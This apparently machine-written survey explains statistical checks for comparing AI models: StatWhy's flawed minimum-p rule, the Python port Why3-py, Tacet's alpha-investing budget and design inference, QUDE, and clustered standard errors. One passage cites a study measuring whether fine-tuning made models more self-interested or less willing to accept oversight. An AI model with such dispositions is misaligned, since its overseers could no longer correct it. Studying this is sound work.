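Taking the minimum of the two p-values can produce a false positive almost every time. Suppose A's true score is 10 points above B's and equal to C's, with a standard error of 0.0224 for each difference, as in the first example of A and B. Then "A beats both" is false, but the comparison with B gives a p-value below 0.05 in about 99% of samples, and the minimum is below 0.05 at least that often. The maximum is below 0.05 in at most 5% of samples.

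### The null hypothesis behind the minimum

The minimum comes from the paper on belief Hoare logic, where Kawamoto and colleagues prove an inequality that is correct in itself. Under their general definition, the null hypothesis of the combined "and" test is that both separate null hypotheses are true. The proof in the appendix labels the null hypothesis differently, as the counterpart of "both claims are true", but it still uses a joint distribution in which each test's results follow its own null hypothesis. For A, this means that A beats neither B nor C. In that case, the probability that both tests give results at least as extreme as those observed can't exceed the probability for either test alone, so it is no larger than the smaller p-value.

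The global null is the hypothesis that every separate null hypothesis is true. *Multiple testing* (2026) notes that it is, in a sense, always easier to reject than any of the separate hypotheses, but rejecting it supports only a weak conclusion. For language-processing systems, *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) points out that rejection shows only that one algorithm outperforms another on at least one dataset. The proof considers only the global null, under which A beats neither rival, and leaves out the cases where A beats B and ties with C, yet the rule concludes that A beats both.

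The minimum isn't a valid p-value for the global null either. If A beats neither rival and the tests are independent, the smaller p-value is below 0.05 in 9.75% of cases, as in the p-hacking program. StatWhy rejects the minimum in that program because the analyst claims one hypothesis after two tests. It accepts the minimum if the analyst gives the two tests separate hypotheses and claims both.

Kawamoto and colleagues cite a textbook on multiple comparisons for the principle that an "and" claim does not raise the p-value. They may have been thinking of the intersection-union test, which lets the analyst use the full α for each test without a Bonferroni correction. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* explains that there is only one opportunity to reject the null hypothesis wrongly. But this holds only because every test has to be significant, and taking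 the minimum p-value removes that requirement.

In the paper's main example, a researcher wants to know whether drug 1 works better than both drug 2 and drug 3. The program compares drugs 1 and 2 first, and compares drugs 1 and 3 only if the first p-value is below 0.05. The verified postcondition is that the researcher then believes both differences with a p-value of at most the smaller of the two p-values. If the first test gives 0.001, this conclusion holds whatever the second test's result.

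The logic lets an analyst report either 0.001 or the correct figure, 0.60, for "A beats both", because a belief held at one p-value is also held at any larger one. Changing the minimum to a maximum in `compose_pvs` would probably be a small repair.

Some claims are stronger than "at least one" but weaker than "all". Suppose a developer compares A and B on five benchmarks, gets p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.20 and 0.60, and wants to claim that A is better on at least three. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) describes a method by Benjamini and Heller for such claims. With Bonferroni's rule, the analyst sets aside the two smallest p-values and triples the smallest of the remaining three, which gives 0.03. In StatWhy, the analyst would have to write the claim with "and" and "or", so the result would depend on the minimum rule.

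### What a proof inherits from its specification

The solver correctly proved that the program returns the same number as `compose_pvs`, and the soundness theorem correctly guarantees that conclusions follow from the logic's definitions. Neither result shows that `compose_pvs` returns a valid p-value, because that function is part of the specification, and an error in the specification carries over to any program verified against it.

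Such mistakes are easy to make. One-way analysis of variance tests the null hypothesis that several groups all have the same mean against the alternative that at least one pair differs. In StatWhy's documentation, the example program correctly joins the pairs with "or", but the surrounding text joins them with "and", as if every pair differed. The error is harmless there because the solver reads only the code. The same error in a contract would affect every analysis that used the test.

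A simulation could catch such errors without formal logic. Someone could generate a few thousand datasets in which A is far ahead of B and level with C, apply the rule for "both", and count how often it gives a p-value below 0.05. A valid rule would give one at most 5% of the time, while taking the minimum of the two p-values would give one nearly always. Each contract needs this check only once, but an error in a contract can affect every program that relies on it.

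### Moving the check to Python

StatWhy reads OCaml, but most people who evaluate AI systems write Python. *Why3-py* (Tanaka and Kawamoto, July 2026) presents a tool that brings the same checks to Python programs. The analyst writes preconditions and postconditions in comments that begin with `#@`. Python ignores comments, so the same file runs normally and can also be given to the verifier.

Why3-py must first determine the variables' types, because Python uses the same plus sign for whole numbers and real numbers, while Why3's language distinguishes between them. It gets the types from mypy, an existing program that checks Python types without running the code. Mypy can often infer the type of a local variable, but the analyst must write out the types for statistical functions from external libraries. Why3-py then translates the program into Why3's language, and Why3 and a solver verify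 it.

The statistical calculations usually happen inside SciPy, a large scientific library that Why3 can't verify. Why3-py replaces each SciPy function with a contract from StatWhy 1.4 and assumes that the real function satisfies it. The StatWhy 1.4 documentation gives the minimum rule for "and", so Python users presumably get that rule too.

Tanaka and Kawamoto demonstrate the tool on a meta-analysis of three independent studies that tested whether a medicine is harmful. The studies' p-values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The program combines them with Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values and calculates how often chance alone would give a product that small or smaller. The product is 0.006 and the combined p-value is about 0.115. Like other tests of the global null, Fisher's method can show only that at least one of the studies reflects a real effect.

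The annotation states that the three inputs are p-values, that the analyst is looking for an excess of small ones, and which findings would lead the analyst to report a risk. Verification still fails because the annotation omits some requirements, including that there was no publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish significant results more readily than others. The program itself runs without an error and prints its answer, so an analyst who ran it without verifying it would get no warning.

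Publication bias can make Fisher's method useless. Suppose the medicine is harmless but journals publish only studies with a p-value below 0.05. Even if all three published p-values were just under 0.05, the combined value would be about 0.006. Smaller p-values would lower it further, so we would conclude that the medicine is harmful every time. Combining published comparisons of two AI models would mislead us in the same way if developers released only the benchmarks on which their own model won.

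For the check to pass, the analyst has to add a line stating that the p-values are a sample from a uniform distribution, which is how they are distributed when there is no effect and no selection. The analyst declares this condition, just as they declare normality for a t-test. Why3-py detects when the line is missing, but it cannot detect unpublished studies.

Checks are slower in Why3-py than in StatWhy but still practical. Checking each meta-analysis method took at most 8 seconds for 2 to 30 studies. Checking Tukey's test took 10.90 seconds for two groups and 87.86 seconds for seven, compared with 0.37 and 16.39 seconds in StatWhy. The researchers used different computers, so the language accounts for only part of the difference. Neither set of timings goes beyond seven groups, which make 21 pairs, while a leaderboard of 30 AI systems would have 435.

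### Verifying an ordinary evaluation script

Why3-py accepts numerical calculations, branches, loops and calls to library functions that have contracts. It covers only programs that mypy can analyse and excludes code that relies heavily on Python's dynamic features, such as data structures that the program builds as it runs. A typical evaluation script relies heavily on such features when it reads result files into a table, groups the scores by model and benchmark in a dictionary, and runs a test on every combination it finds.

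The analyst would therefore have to separate the statistics from the rest of the script. The code that loads and groups the scores could stay unchanged outside the verified part. A small function with declared types would receive the scores and call the tests through StatWhy's versions of the SciPy functions. If the function ran the tests in a loop, the analyst would also need to describe how each pass adds to the record, using a loop invariant, a statement that holds before and after each pass. For a handful of tests, it would be easier to list the comparisons one by one.

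The annotations are short. The multiple-comparison examples need about 30 syntax-tree nodes, roughly the number of names and operators in the formulas. Tanaka and Kawamoto suggest that users adapt StatWhy's existing conditions instead of writing their own.

A bigger obstacle is that StatWhy has no contract for the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, or for any test that accounts for questions sharing a passage. An evaluator who needs one of these would have to write the contract and then persuade readers that it is correct.

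### Tests that never enter the record

The final version of *StatWhy* says that the tool prevents p-hacking "by ensuring that all hypothesis tests are described in the program", but only the analyst can ensure this. An analyst who splits the p-hacking program into two files can declare an empty record in each, so that both pass, and then delete the file that gave 0.30.

Even with a single file, a proof covers only one execution of the program, starting from an empty record. An analyst can run the same verified script on ten benchmarks and report the best result, and the record for each execution will contain only one test. StatWhy's `[@run]` attribute also tells the verifier to skip a definition that exists only for running the program, so any test inside that definition would leave no entry in the record.

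An analyst can use a precondition to declare earlier tests run outside the program. In belief Hoare logic, the rule for a second test starts from a history that already contains the first test and its p-value, so the combined p-value will include the declared tests. This works only if the analyst remembers those tests and reports them honestly. It doesn't help with the garden of forking paths, where there is no earlier test to declare.

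The verifier therefore proves that the reported p-value is calculated correctly from the record, but it relies on the programmer's declaration that the record started empty. Kawamoto and colleagues describe `is_empty` as a reminder to check that no earlier test took place. Anyone else who wants to check this needs evidence from outside the program, such as timestamped logs of every run.

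## Tacet: a language that refuses unsupported comparisons of AI systems

StatWhy's t-test contracts can't describe questions that share a passage. Tacet, a Python library that Chiké Abuah presented in August 2026, requires the analyst to declare how the data are arranged and uses that to determine the appropriate test. It also keeps a running error budget, so the analyst doesn't need to know in advance how many comparisons there will be. Abuah built Tacet mainly for benchmarks that mark each item as a pass or a fail.

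An analyst can compute and print scores freely in Tacet, and only a claim, such as "A beats B", uses the budget. If too little of the budget is left for the claim, or the test doesn't suit the data, Tacet stops with an error message. Ordinary analysis code gives no such warning. *The Fault in our Stats* (Turcotte and Mehta, 2025) notes that programs that misuse statistics don't crash and often return reasonable-looking numbers. Of the 90 Python notebooks it examined, only two corrected for multiple comparisons.

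### What the analyst declares

For models A and B, a Tacet analysis looks roughly like this:

    board = study.observe(rows,
                          artifact = (model, passage, question),
                          cluster  = passage,
                          passed   = the answer is correct)
    study.claim("A beats B", board[A] versus board[B])

The `artifact` line declares the unit of analysis. An artifact is the output of one generation, in this case one model's answer to one question, and Tacet counts it once however many checks apply to it. If a model writes one patch that changes seven functions, and nine tests check the patch, the unit could be either the patch or the function. Abuah says it depends on whether the model can misunderstand one function without breaking the others, and that can't be determined from the data alone.

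When several checks apply to one artifact, Tacet combines them into a single result that is a pass only if every check passes. This changes the estimand from the share of checks passed to the share of artifacts that passed every check. Suppose two models each write 25 patches with four tests per patch, and each model fails 10 of its 100 tests. One model's failures are spread over ten patches and the other's are concentrated in three. The models have identical scores when counted by test, with a p-value of 1, but they score 15 and 22 out of 25 when counted by patch, with a p-value of 0.0507.

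Folding shrinks the sample, which usually weakens the evidence but sometimes strengthens it. In 4,000 simulated comparisons, Abuah found that folding raised the p-value in 86.9% of cases and lowered it in 6.3%, once from 0.044 to 0.0016.

The `cluster` line declares the level at which observations are independent. Here, it declares that passages are independent of one another, though answers about the same passage may not be. An analyst who wants Tacet to choose the test before it reads any data also supplies a schema. The schema specifies which field identifies an observation within a selection (the question) and which fields determine others (each question belongs to one passage).

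The last declaration is an optional upper bound on the p-value the analyst expects for each claim. Tacet derives the rest of the analysis from these declarations without checking whether they are true.

### Choosing the test from the schema

Tacet works out the design of a comparison in four steps:

1. List the fields that the two sides fix to different values. For A against B, this is only the model.
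2. Add any field that determines a field already on the list, and repeat until there is nothing to add.
3. If the identifying field is not on the list, the comparison is paired, because both sides can contain the same questions.
4. If the analyst declared a cluster field, the comparison is clustered, unless both sides fix that field to the same value.

The direction of the second step matters. Suppose each passage also has a topic, and the analyst compares A's answers on science passages with its answers on legal passages. Because the topics differ, the passages must differ, and so must the questions. No question appears on both sides, so the comparison is unpaired.

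| Comparison | Paired? | Clustered? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on science questions against A on legal questions, with no clusters declared | No | No | Fisher's exact test |
| A against B, with no clusters declared | Yes | No | McNemar's exact test |
| A against B, with passages declared as clusters | Yes | Yes | Cluster sign-flip test |
| A on science passages against A on legal passages, with passages declared as clusters | No | Yes | None, so Tacet refuses |

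Fisher's exact test compares two unrelated groups. It keeps the total number of passes fixed and computes how often a random division of the results between the groups would give a gap at least as unlikely as the observed one. McNemar's exact test applies the coin-toss test to the questions where A and B disagree.

The cluster sign-flip test treats each passage as a single coin toss. For each passage, it subtracts the number of questions that only B answered correctly from the number that only A did. It then adds up these differences and takes the absolute value of the total. The p-value is the share of all possible ways of reversing the differences' signs that give an absolute total at least as large.

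Suppose the 75 questions that only A answered correctly make up 15 whole passages, the 50 that only B answered correctly make up 10, and the models agree on all the remaining passages. McNemar's test still gives a p-value of about 0.03, because it treats the five questions in each passage as independent coin tosses, for a total of 125. The sign-flip test treats each passage as one toss, so A wins 15 of 25 and the p-value is about 0.42.

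The sign-flip test allows any dependence within a passage, but its null hypothesis is slightly stronger than equal accuracy. Under the null hypothesis, each passage's difference is as likely to favour A by a given amount as to favour B by the same amount. Two equally accurate systems could fail this condition if, for example, A won on a few passages by a lot and B won on many by a little.

Tacet refuses comparisons that are clustered but unpaired because the sign-flip test works by subtracting scores on matched questions. Abuah tried the test on two such groups that each passed 8 of 16 items, and the p-value was either 1 or 0.0078, depending only on the order of the rows. Suitable tests exist, including one that permutes whole clusters between the groups, but Tacet doesn't include them. An evaluator therefore needs another tool to test whether A is better at science than at law.

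An analyst may name a test instead of letting Tacet choose. Tacet accepts a test that allows for clustering the data don't have, because the only risk is lower statistical power. It rejects a test that ignores declared clustering, treats paired data as unpaired, or treats unpaired data as paired. Treating A's and B's answers as unrelated samples would therefore produce an error message.

### What the design proof covers

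Abuah proved that if the schema is true and Tacet classes a comparison as paired, no two observations on the same side will share a matching key. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The program can also test the keys when the data arrive, and it stops if they are not unique. Neither the proof nor this test shows that a key means the same thing on both sides. If "question 12" was a different question for each model, the paired comparison would match unrelated answers without raising an error.

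The fourth step of the design check also leaves a gap. If A and B are compared on 200 coding tasks from one repository, both sides fix the cluster field to the same value, so Tacet classes the data as unclustered and uses McNemar's test. Abuah calls this case safe. But the declaration allowed tasks from the same repository to depend on one another, and all 200 tasks share a repository. McNemar's test is valid if the claim concerns only that repository and its tasks are independent once the repository is fixed, which is an additional assumption that the schema doesn't record.

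Tacet also cannot find clusters that nobody declared. An optional warning flags fields with few distinct values, but it is off by default. On the coding leaderboard that Abuah uses as the main example, leaving out the clusters changes some p-values by a factor of up to 48.

### Marking samples chosen by their results

Abuah describes two clinical trials that report the same result for a subgroup. In one, the subgroup is patients over 65, whom the researchers could have picked out before the trial began. In the other, it is patients who responded to treatment, whom nobody could identify until the results were in. The p-values may be identical, but the code that selected the patients shows the difference.

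Tacet records this difference in a purity bit, a label that is either "clean" or "read". A sample stays clean when the analyst selects it by a key, for example by taking all questions about one passage. It is marked as read when the selection rule receives the outcomes, as it must to pick out all questions that B got wrong. The "read" label is permanent and passes to anything computed from the sample. Tacet checks only which form of selection the analyst wrote, so a sample is marked as read even if the rule receives the outcomes and ignores them.

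The corresponding condition, that outcomes can't affect which items are in a clean sample, is also proved as a theorem in Lean. Replacing every score with a different one would leave the same items in the selection.

Tacet also reports a footprint, the set of artifacts that a value depends on. If an analyst looks at 15 artifacts and keeps the eight that failed, the footprint still includes all 15. The footprint doesn't affect whether Tacet accepts a claim, but it gives readers some idea of how much the analyst examined.

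A sample marked as read can't support a one-sided or pre-registered claim. One-sided claims are easier to support because their p-values can be half those of two-sided claims. Tacet still accepts two-sided claims about such a sample but doesn't correct their p-values for the selection, which can have severe consequences.

In the case where A and B differ on 25 whole passages, 15 favouring A and 10 favouring B, the p-value on the full data is 0.42. If only the questions that B got wrong are selected, B scores zero by construction, so all 15 passages with a difference favour A and the sign-flip p-value is 2/2¹⁵, or about 0.00006. Selecting only the questions that A got wrong leaves 10 passages with a difference, all favouring B, and the p-value is about 0.002. With its default settings, Tacet would therefore accept both "A beats B" and "B beats A".

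### Pre-registration as a typing rule

Tacet enforces pre-registration with a type system, a set of rules that a program must satisfy before it counts as well formed. The analyst may write a plan only before the `observe` command, which reads the data and seals the plan. Each entry in the plan contains a name for the claim, an optional bound, a choice of a one-sided or two-sided test, and the keys that select each side. An entry can't include an observed score, so the plan can't depend on data that `observe` has not yet read.

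A one-sided claim passes only if the plan contains a matching entry and both samples are clean. Unlike StatWhy's rule for one-sided tests, this rule lets an evaluator predict that A will win while accepting that B might. Registering a two-sided claim marks it as confirmatory but doesn't make it easier for the claim to pass.

The analyst must make the planned claims in their planned order and may make each only once. The analyst may skip a claim, but the report shows the omission. Abuah wrote small programs that each broke one rule, such as opening a plan too late or reordering the claims, and Tacet rejected all of them.

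The rule establishes only the order of commands within one analysis, so it cannot show that the analyst wrote the plan before seeing the results. Only a dated record outside the program can do that. An analyst can read the results, create a second `study` object further down the same file, and register a plan that fits those results. The rule also does not detect whether the analyst deleted inconvenient rows before calling `observe`.

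### How the error budget works

The Bonferroni correction requires the number of tests, which an evaluator working through a leaderboard may not know. In 2008, the statisticians Dean Foster and Robert Stine published an alternative, alpha-investing. The analyst starts with a small amount of "wealth" and stakes part of it on each test. A significant result adds to the wealth available for later tests, and an insignificant one reduces it.

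In Tacet, the stake is a fixed fraction *i* of the current wealth *W*, and Tacet supports a claim if its p-value is at or below the stake. The stake is always lost, but a supported claim earns a refund ω:

    stake        = i × W
    new wealth   = (1 − i) × W + ω    if p ≤ stake
    new wealth   = (1 − i) × W        if p > stake

For α = 0.05, the defaults are i = 0.5, a starting wealth of 0.025 and a refund of 0.025. The threshold for the first claim is therefore 0.0125, a quarter of the usual 0.05, even if the analyst makes no other claim. Repeated successes raise the wealth towards 0.05 and the threshold towards 0.025, but no higher. A McNemar p-value of 0.03 for A and B would therefore fail at any point in the analysis.

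Abuah takes two comparisons from the leaderboard, with p-values of 0.00195 and 0.01367, and makes the claims in both orders:

| Order | p-value | Wealth before | Stake | Result | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger claim first | 0.00195 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | Supported | 0.0375 |
| | 0.01367 | 0.0375 | 0.01875 | Supported | 0.04375 |
| Weaker claim first | 0.01367 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | Refused | 0.0125 |
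| | 0.00195 | 0.0125 | 0.00625 | Supported | 0.03125 |

The same evidence supports two claims in one order and only one in the other. The weaker claim narrowly fails if tested first, but passes after the stronger one, whose success brings a refund that raises the p-value threshold. Each further failure halves the wealth, so after five in a row the next claim needs a p-value of about 0.0004.

The error guarantee requires an order that doesn't depend on the p-values, so the analyst may use submission dates or a random order but may not put the smallest p-values first. Tacet can't tell how the analyst chose the order. By default, its error messages also show the p-value of a refused claim, and the analyst can submit the same comparison under a new name once the budget recovers. Two optional settings, used together, prevent this.

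Tacet's rule differs slightly from Foster and Stine's original, which deducts somewhat more than the stake, but only after a failure. Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, proved that a class of such rules controls the same error rate. The class includes a rule with Tacet's update, which they call alpha spending with rewards. In their simulations, one test in ten had a real effect and each test used a tenth of the current wealth. The average number of correct discoveries per sequence was 0.56 for a budget without rewards, 0.87 for the original rule and 0.86 for alpha spending with rewards.

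### The error rate that the budget controls

The budget limits the marginal false discovery rate:

    mFDR = E[V] / (E[R] + η)

*R* is the number of supported claims, *V* is the number of those that are false positives, and E means the average over many repetitions of the analysis. The constant η is 0.95 by default. If none of the systems differ, every supported claim is a false positive, and an mFDR of at most 0.05 means an average of at most 0.05 false positives per analysis, so the chance of even one is at most 5%. If an analysis finds 19 real differences on average, the bound allows an average of about one false positive.

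The mFDR differs from the ordinary false discovery rate, which is the average share of an analyst's discoveries that are false. In Abuah's simulation of 4,000 analyses with equally good models, all the discoveries were false, yet the mFDR was 0.0031 because discoveries were rare. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) notes that alpha-investing has no general guarantee for the ordinary rate. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) later provided one for the generalized class, with a bound that depends on the starting wealth and a constant that limits the rewards. Tacet's theorem covers only the mFDR.

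### Checking the budget before reading the data

Without data, Tacet can't know which claims will earn refunds. The declared bounds fill this gap. If an analyst promises a p-value of at most 0.01 and the stake will be 0.0125, the claim will succeed as long as the promise holds, and Tacet can count on the refund when it checks the next claim. One of Abuah's example files declares three comparisons of coding models:

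| Claim | Declared bound | Stake | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen beats CodeQwen | 0.01 | 0.01250 | Affordable |
| Qwen beats Stable-Code | 0.01 | 0.01875 | Affordable |
| Qwen beats OpenCoder | 0.04 | 0.02188 | Refused |

The checker reads the source file without running it. It handles claims the analyst has written out in full, including those made in a loop over a list in the file, but excludes any that depend on data. It checks a plan with 10,000 claims in about a fifth of a second.

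A theorem shows that if the actual p-values stay within their bounds, Tacet will later support every claim that the checker certified. The proof uses the fact that a smaller p-value never reduces the wealth, so the actual wealth is at least as large as predicted. The certificate assumes that the analyst makes no unplanned claims before the certified ones, because an extra failure could use up the wealth that the certified claims need.

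An evaluator can get a bound from a power analysis, which estimates how small a p-value to expect from a difference of a given size. If the bound is too optimistic, a certified claim may fail, but the error guarantee still holds because Tacet always uses the real p-value to update the budget.

### The four hypotheses of the error-control theorem

The main theorem states that the mFDR is at most α after any number of claims fixed in advance. It has four hypotheses:

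| Hypothesis | In plain words | How it is settled |
|---|---|---|
| Complete account | The budget covers every claim the analyst made | Declared |
| Validity within each claim | The observations depend on one another only in the ways the schema allows | Declared |
| Validity given earlier claims | When there is no real difference, the chance that a p-value falls at or below its stake is at most the stake, whatever the earlier results were | Declared |
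| Bounded refund | The refund is at most α and the starting wealth at most αη | Proved for the default settings |

The proof depends on how V − αR + W changes during the analysis. If there is no real difference, a claim with stake *s* succeeds with probability at most *s*. Success adds 1 − α + ω to the quantity, and the stake always subtracts *s*, so the average change is at most *s*(ω − α). This is never positive if the refund ω is at most α. If there is a real difference, success adds ω − α, which is also never positive. The quantity therefore never rises on average, and since the wealth can't fall below zero, E[V] is at most αE[R] plus the starting wealth. Dividing by E[R] + η gives the bound.

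Abuah proved this theorem in Lean in full generality, without gaps. The proof explicitly assumes the third and fourth hypotheses. The first two connect the mathematics to a real analysis and are outside the proof. The proof covers a mathematical model of Tacet, not the Python code that analysts run.

The first hypothesis does not hold if an analyst deletes a failed claim, because deleting it returns the stake. In Abuah's simulation with eight equally good models and 28 comparisons, the mFDR was 0.010 for an honest analyst and 0.117 for one who deleted failed claims. With 20 models and 190 comparisons, the figures were 0.012 and 0.531.

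The third hypothesis can fail even when the analyst does nothing wrong. Suppose A, B and C are equally good and answer the same questions. If A beats B because it was lucky on those questions, it is also more likely to beat C. Given the first result, the second p-value is therefore too likely to be small. Most leaderboards compare systems on the same questions. Abuah did not verify the hypothesis for either of the two published benchmarks in the paper.

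Abuah generated artificial data, with separate questions for each comparison, to show that an analysis can meet all four hypotheses. In these data, model C was better than A and B, which were equally good. Before generating the data for the final run, Abuah declared bounds of 0.01 for the two real differences. The claims that C beats A and that C beats B succeeded, with p-values of 0.00012 and 0.00244, and Tacet refused "A beats B", which had a p-value of 0.90. An evaluator could copy this design, but a large comparison would need many questions because each pair of models requires its own set.

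The theorem also assumes that the number of claims doesn't depend on the results, so it doesn't cover someone who stops when the budget runs out, as most analysts probably would.

### Testing the checker on 599 programs

To test whether the code behaves as the affordability theorem predicts, Abuah generated 599 random programs with 4,880 claims and compared the checker's advance verdicts with the results at run time. When the declared bounds held, Tacet never refused a claim the checker had certified.

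Half of the programs used real comparisons of eight code models on 15 tasks. These were a weak test. So few tasks can't produce very small p-values, and the checker certified only 18 claims, each the first in its program. The other half used artificial data with 150 to 400 tasks. With this data, the checker certified 1,120 claims when the bounds were exact, including 566 that followed a failed claim in the same program.

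Abuah also declared bounds ten times smaller than the real p-values. The checker then certified 820 claims that Tacet refused at run time, so the test could detect false bounds. When the bounds were overly cautious, at three times too large, the checker certified nothing on the 15-task data, but on the artificial data the number of certified claims fell only from 1,120 to 1,029.

These tests only compare two parts of Tacet with each other. Abuah did not measure how often Tacet refuses a valid analysis. Nobody outside the project has tested it on their own work, so the effort of writing the declarations is also unknown.

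### An honest but fallible analyst

Abuah designed Tacet for an analyst who makes mistakes but isn't trying to cheat. The library runs inside the analyst's own Python program, where the wealth is an ordinary number that anyone can overwrite. Someone determined to get round the budget has several easier options:

- Creating a new `study` object for each claim restores the full budget every time.
- Converting a tracked value to a plain number removes its footprint. Tacet counts one way of doing this but not all of them.
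- An "if" statement can suppress a claim when the scores look unpromising, and this leaves no trace.
- The command that charges the budget accepts any p-value, including one from an unsuitable test that the analyst ran elsewhere.

Honest analysts can run into some of these problems too. It is natural to print the scores first and then test the comparison that looks interesting, but the choice of test then depends on the data, a problem known as the garden of forking paths. Analysts can also be misled by a claim's name, because "A beats B" is only a label on a two-sided test. Tacet will support the claim even if B scored higher, unless the analyst turns on an option that checks the direction.

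### Tacet, QUDE and StatWhy

QUDE, which researchers at Brown University presented in 2017, is the closest earlier system to Tacet. *Researchers look to add statistical safeguards to data analysis and visualization software* (Brown University, 2017) describes it as adding real-time safeguards to software for interactive data exploration. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) had set out the method under the name AWARE. Like Tacet, QUDE uses alpha-investing, but the two systems have different rules for what counts as a test.

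QUDE does not count a chart of the whole dataset as a hypothesis test. Unless the user says otherwise, it does count a filtered chart, such as one showing the salaries of unmarried people with doctorates, as a test of whether the filter makes a difference. Zhao and colleagues based this rule on studies of more than 50 users, who tended to treat even slight visual differences as insights and let them guide what they looked at next.

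Tacet's correction for multiple comparisons counts only the comparisons an evaluator makes claims about, not the ones they look at. If an evaluator prints the scores of 30 models and claims only the largest gap, Tacet counts one comparison, although the evaluator effectively chose it from 435. QUDE's default would count many of the comparisons the evaluator looked at, at the risk of counting charts from which the user drew no conclusion. A pre-registered plan solves the problem in Tacet, but only for evaluators who write one.

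QUDE's weakness is that it doesn't account for dependence between results. Zhao and colleagues assume that the hypotheses and their p-values are independent, and QUDE users can't declare that two results come from the same passage. Tacet uses such declarations to choose each test, but dependence between claims remains a problem for both systems. Tacet also includes QUDE's five rules for setting stakes, although its proofs don't cover them.

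Tacet and StatWhy check largely different things. StatWhy's paired t-test requires the analyst to assert that the data are paired, while Tacet derives this from the keys. StatWhy also requires the analyst to state conditions such as normality, but Tacet accepts a p-value from another test without requiring such conditions to be stated. With StatWhy, the analyst fixes the set of tests when writing the annotations, while Tacet can handle a sequence of tests whose length is not yet known. *StatWhy* leaves control of the false discovery rate to future work.

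Tacet also avoids StatWhy's error with "both" claims, because it tests each comparison separately. With the earlier p-values of 0.001 against B and 0.60 against C, it would support the claim about B and refuse the one about C.

Abuah suggests that the two approaches could work together, with StatWhy verifying the conditions of each test and Tacet counting the result against the budget. Nobody has built software that connects them.

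## Correlated questions and repeated runs in benchmark scores

The correct p-value for A and B depends on how strongly answers about the same passage are correlated, which neither StatWhy nor Tacet measures. Miller gives a formula that estimates this correlation from the scores.

### The clustered standard error

Let dᵢ be A's score minus B's on question *i*, and let d̄ be the mean of the *n* = 500 differences. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all pairs of terms, so:

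    variance of d̄ = (1/n²) × (sum of n variances + covariances of all pairs)

If the questions are independent, every covariance is zero. What remains is the variance of one difference divided by 500, which is the formula behind the standard error of 0.0224. If only the passages are independent, the covariance is still zero for two questions from different passages, but it may not be for two questions from the same passage. Miller estimates each surviving term by a product of deviations from the mean:

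    clustered SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over passages of Σᵢ Σⱼ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄) )

The double sum for one passage is the square of that passage's total deviation. An analyst can therefore add up the five deviations in each passage, square each total, add the 100 squares, take the square root of the sum and divide by 500.

A shortcut shows how large the effect is. Suppose every passage has *m* questions and any two differences within a passage have the same correlation ρ. Each question then contributes its own variance plus *m* − 1 covariances, each ρ times as large. The variance of the mean grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect. If ρ is 0.3 for A and B:

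    design effect  = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2
    standard error = 0.0224 × √2.2 ≈ 0.0332
    z              = 0.05 / 0.0332 ≈ 1.51
    p              ≈ 0.13

The 500 questions carry as much information about the difference as 227 independent ones would, and the result is no longer significant. The p-value rises above 0.05 once ρ exceeds about 0.075, so a much weaker correlation would also have made the result non-significant.

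With 100 passages of five questions each, it is hard to show that the correlation is below that level and so justify the simpler formula. An estimate of ρ has a standard error of roughly 0.04, which is too large to reliably distinguish 0.05 from 0.10. With this many passages, the clustered formula works whether or not the answers are correlated, so the analyst can use it from the start and avoid choosing the main test based on a preliminary one.

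In Miller's measurements on real models, the clustered standard error was about three times the naive one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM (250 maths questions, each in ten languages) and 1.10 times on RACE-H (reading questions from school exams). If all the clusters in a benchmark were the same size, these ratios would imply within-cluster correlations of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H.

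Those are correlations between one model's scores, though, and the comparison of A and B needs the correlation between differences. The two can be far apart, for the same reason that pairing helps in the first place:

    variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B
                        = 0.21 + 0.2275 − 2 × 0.095 = 0.2475

These figures assume that A scores 70% and B scores 65%. Subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes what they share, including the shared effects of whole passages. A passage that is hard for both models makes each model's five scores more alike but has little effect on the differences, while a passage that suits A and not B does affect them. An analyst therefore has to compute ρ from the differences rather than copy it from a table of single-model results.

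### Shared templates and paraphrased questions

How much this matters varies widely between benchmarks. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the correlation on GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths questions into templates and generates many variants of each. For a small maths model, the correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74, compared with typically about 0.03 between coding tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified.

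With a correlation of 0.74, extra variants of the same template add almost no information. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and measured how much the score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. Intervals that treated the problems as independent stayed the same width, so the share of 95% intervals that contained the score on the full pool fell from 99% to 51%.

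Resampling whole templates instead of single problems raised coverage only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates vary. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ beforehand on other questions and multiplying the width of the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. Coverage was then between 93% and 98% for ordinary accuracy, but it stayed well below 95% in the most concentrated designs when the score was whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded.

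Paraphrases are an extreme case of shared templates. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning had made models more self-interested or less willing to accept oversight. The test set for each of these two traits had 30 questions in six wordings, or 180 prompts. Kaplan used the question as the unit of analysis and resampled whole questions. If all six wordings always got the same answer, treating the 180 prompts as independent observations would make the standard error too small by a factor of √6, or about 2.4.

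An item-level log reveals this kind of dependence only if it has a column for the right grouping, whether that is the passage, template or original question. Qiu's first analysis kept the templates used to estimate ρ separate from those used to check it. But GSM-Symbolic has three difficulty levels built from the same 100 original questions, and of the roughly 35 original questions in the first group, between 28 and 37 also appeared in the second group at another level. A log with only template names would not have shown this overlap. When Qiu redid the split by original question, the main result held, but the correction for 16 attempts worked less well than it had first appeared to.

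### Repeated runs of one question

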